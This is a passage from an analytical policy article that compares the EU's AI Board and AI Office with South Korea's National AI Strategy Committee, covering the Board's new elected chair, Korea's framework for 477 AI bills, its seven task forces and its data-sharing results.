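These visits partly address a complaint by Novelli and colleagues that the panel's advice reaches the Board mostly through the AI Office, since the panel's chair can now speak to national representatives directly. But the published summaries describe only exchanges of information and possible "synergies", with no joint opinion or division of tasks. The forum is considering work on AI agents and the panel is planning work on loss of control, so they could easily both study the same question.

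The Board's members discussed recent AI capabilities and incidents, and the use of AI to automate AI research. It is unclear from the Commission's summary whether they discussed the Hugging Face case. They also compared their progress in appointing market surveillance authorities, running regulatory sandboxes and dealing with prohibited practices. Governments were still discussing appointments more than 15 months after the deadline, which suggests that much work remained at national level.

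Certain organisations must assess how a high-risk AI system affects people's rights. The AI Office drafted a template for these assessments with input from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and the Commission is collecting comments on it until 15 January 2027. Organisations will send their completed assessments to national market surveillance authorities, so a shared template should make the results easier to compare across countries.

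### An elected chair for the AI Board

At its November meeting the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, under which its members will elect a chair for two years. Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, which rotates among member states every six months. The next meeting, probably in early March 2027, will be the first under the new rules, so Lithuania will not automatically become chair when it takes over the Council presidency in January.

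A chair serving two years could follow one subject from the first discussion to the final advice. Under the six-month rotation, Ireland's turn would have ended on 31 December, even if the Commission was still working on the Hugging Face case. A longer term also gives the chair time to learn how the AI Office works, which may matter because the Office prepares the Board's agenda. A new chair is more likely to accept that agenda unchanged.

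An elected chair also needs support from other members, and may feel freer to disagree with the government that holds the presidency. That government usually wants to complete its programme of EU laws, and an argument with the Commission over AI enforcement could hinder that.

Small countries may get fewer turns as chair if members elect one for two years. Rotation gives each of the 27 member states a turn every thirteen and a half years. With two-year terms, it would take 54 years for every country to serve once, and elections would not guarantee each country a turn. Members may prefer candidates from countries with large AI teams, which would add to the influence of better-resourced governments. They might also have to decide whether a country that hosts the European headquarters of large AI companies should hold the chair for two years.

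The new rules give the Board no power over national authorities or the Commission. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, so an experienced chair could make that consultation more than a formality. But the Office could go ahead even if every member objected.

### A new vice-chair in Seoul

Ha Jung-woo became full-time vice-chair of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, a ministerial-level post, on 30 August. He had been the first presidential secretary for AI and then ran unsuccessfully for parliament. According to *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* (Jie, 2026), he said at his first press conference that the committee had so far concentrated on strategy and now needed to produce results that people could feel. The presidential office would concentrate on long-term planning and on monitoring how the government carried out its policies.

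Ha promised to settle issues between ministries and remove obstacles for industry. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reported that he gave the permits needed to build AI data centres as an example. He also wanted to review the government's project to develop advanced Korean AI models. Critics doubted that officials were evaluating these models properly and that the models could compete with the best foreign ones.

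About 60 people, including members from inside and outside government, attended the full meeting on 6 November (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Ha presided instead of President Lee. One absence shows little, particularly as two deputy prime ministers attended, one of whom runs MSIT, but regular absences could weaken the committee's authority over ministers.

### A common approach to 477 bills

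In the roughly 29 months to 19 October, South Korea's government and members of its parliament introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's full four years. The monthly rate is about 4.7 times as high, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, an article for ZDNet Korea. Some of these bills only mention AI, so the count overstates the number that would regulate it. Even so, ministries could easily end up with different definitions and duties for the same product.

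The committee responded with a framework for AI legislation. Under it, a ministry that wants to deal with a new AI problem should first consider amending the AI Basic Act, another existing law or the detailed rules under them, and propose a separate AI law only if that is not enough. The committee also wants ministries to clarify existing standards for companies rather than add duties.

If the government wanted stronger protection for children who use AI companions, officials following the framework would first look at the Basic Act and at laws on child protection and online services. They would need a good reason to write a separate "AI companion act" with its own regulator.

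The framework leaves room for new laws in three situations:

- **Defence and national security.** The AI Basic Act does not cover these fields, so there is no general AI law to amend. The committee wants the government to consider separate legislation first.
- **Urgent industrial needs.** A separate law is possible where speed matters for competitiveness, as with AI data centres.
- **Serious misuse.** The government should legislate quickly if AI creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it.

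The second exception is the loosest, because almost any industry can say that it needs a law quickly to stay competitive. It also fits Ha's complaint ten weeks earlier about data centre permits. The committee made a special law possible but did not decide which permits ministries should shorten or give up.

The preference for existing laws could also affect how influence is divided between ministries. MSIT administers the AI Basic Act, so each amendment to that Act would tend to give it more work and influence. An amendment to a medical or financial law would leave the subject with the ministry that already knows it. The reports of the meeting do not cover how officials should choose between the two, and ministries have an obvious reason to disagree.

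The committee will help ministries use the framework when they draft AI laws and will check whether they follow it. 김 describes no veto, penalty or deadline for these checks. In practice, the committee would have to rely on its mandatory improvement plans, reports to the president and embarrassing a minister in front of colleagues. It has even less control over members of parliament, who can introduce their own bills and ignore the framework.

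ITIF's objection that the committee acts as a "master regulator" applies better to this decision than to the committee's earlier work, because the committee is now telling ministries how to make rules in their own fields. But it specifies only which kind of law to use and leaves the substance to the ministries, so the health ministry could still decide how accurate a cancer test must be.

### Seven task forces

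The committee created the task forces for work that involves several ministries or does not fit an existing organisation. Ha directly oversees the task forces on young people, superintelligence and global cooperation. The table lists the targets Kim reported.

| Task force | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for young people | Not reported | Not reported |
| National response to superintelligence | Find ten tasks to add to the national AI action plan | June 2027 |
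| Global strategic cooperation on AI | Not reported | Not reported |
| National cyber resilience | A system for assessing AI security, and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery in AI data centres | March 2027 |
| AI in culture and content | Not reported | Not reported |
| Training data | A plan to obtain at least one trillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) | Not reported |
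| Korean AI technology from chips to services | Test at least ten combinations of Korean models and chips, develop three services and use them in at least five places | Not reported |

The committee planned to spend November agreeing with ministries on staff, performance measures and schedules, and to start full operation at the end of the month. By early December, the task forces had therefore existed in practice for about a week.

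Numerical targets make it easy to check whether a task force has finished its work, but not whether the work was useful. The superintelligence group could meet its target by listing ten weak ideas. The target for Korean technology is better because a hospital or city office that uses a new service can report whether it works.

The cyber group is the closest South Korean counterpart to the EU's work on the Hugging Face hack. It is preparing for failures before one forces the government to act, while the AI Office had to start by responding to an attack. The AI Safety Institute develops tests for AI risks, so it would be an obvious partner for both the cyber and superintelligence groups, but 김 does not mention any role for it.

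### Evidence of results in South Korea

The committee's clearest measurable result is in data sharing, where its members approved an interior ministry plan to let public bodies find and use each other's data. The ministry has been testing the system since September. It serves 848 institutions, which had registered 54,768 shared datasets by October. Officials can search for data with AI and request datasets that other bodies have not yet shared. The ministry also wants to combine data on problems that cross ministry boundaries, such as youth employment and disasters.

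These figures show that institutions have joined and registered data, but not how often officials use the data or how many requests other bodies refuse. A ministry can register a dataset nobody needs and withhold a valuable one, so the number of refused requests would measure cooperation better.

The committee also presented its own assessment of its first year at an event on 8 September. According to *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (박, 2026), Ha described the year as a time of laying foundations and promised quick improvements that people would notice, such as in the handling of complaints and taxes.

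김's account of the November meeting describes no open dispute between ministries, but this is weak evidence that they agree. Officials usually settle the text before ministers meet in public, and the hardest questions, about staff, money and data centre permits, were still unresolved. The ministries also had little reason to fight over enforcement in 2026, because MSIT had promised not to fine companies under the AI Basic Act during its first year. That promise could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

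### What each system settled quickly

In the EU, the AI Office moved fastest where it could act alone. It could send questions to developers without the agreement of 27 governments, and it sent the first ones within a month. It could also bring in the scientific panel without a formal procedure. Cooperation with national and cybersecurity authorities is much harder to see, and the Commission has not yet decided whether the Act lets it punish anyone for the hack.

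South Korea's committee quickly agreed on principles. It could give all ministries one approach to legislation at a single meeting, whereas the EU's AI Board can only recommend a common approach to national authorities. But the committee left the difficult choices to ministries and parliament, including who should write a defence AI law and how to speed up data centres. The AI Policy Center, which could have studied some of these questions, still had no known operator in July.

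A few months cannot show the lasting effects of either system. The AI Office was responding to an emergency while the South Korean committee was planning, so their speeds are not directly comparable. An early formal investigation would show that the Office is willing to use its powers, but a court could still overturn the result years later. In Seoul, ministries could follow the framework for a few months and then return to writing their own AI laws once the committee turned to other matters.

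Some early evidence should come in March 2027, when the AI Board is due to meet under its new rules and South Korea's cyber task force must deliver its security assessment system and data centre scenarios. Testing those scenarios with the ministries and companies that run the data centres would go beyond the task force's target.
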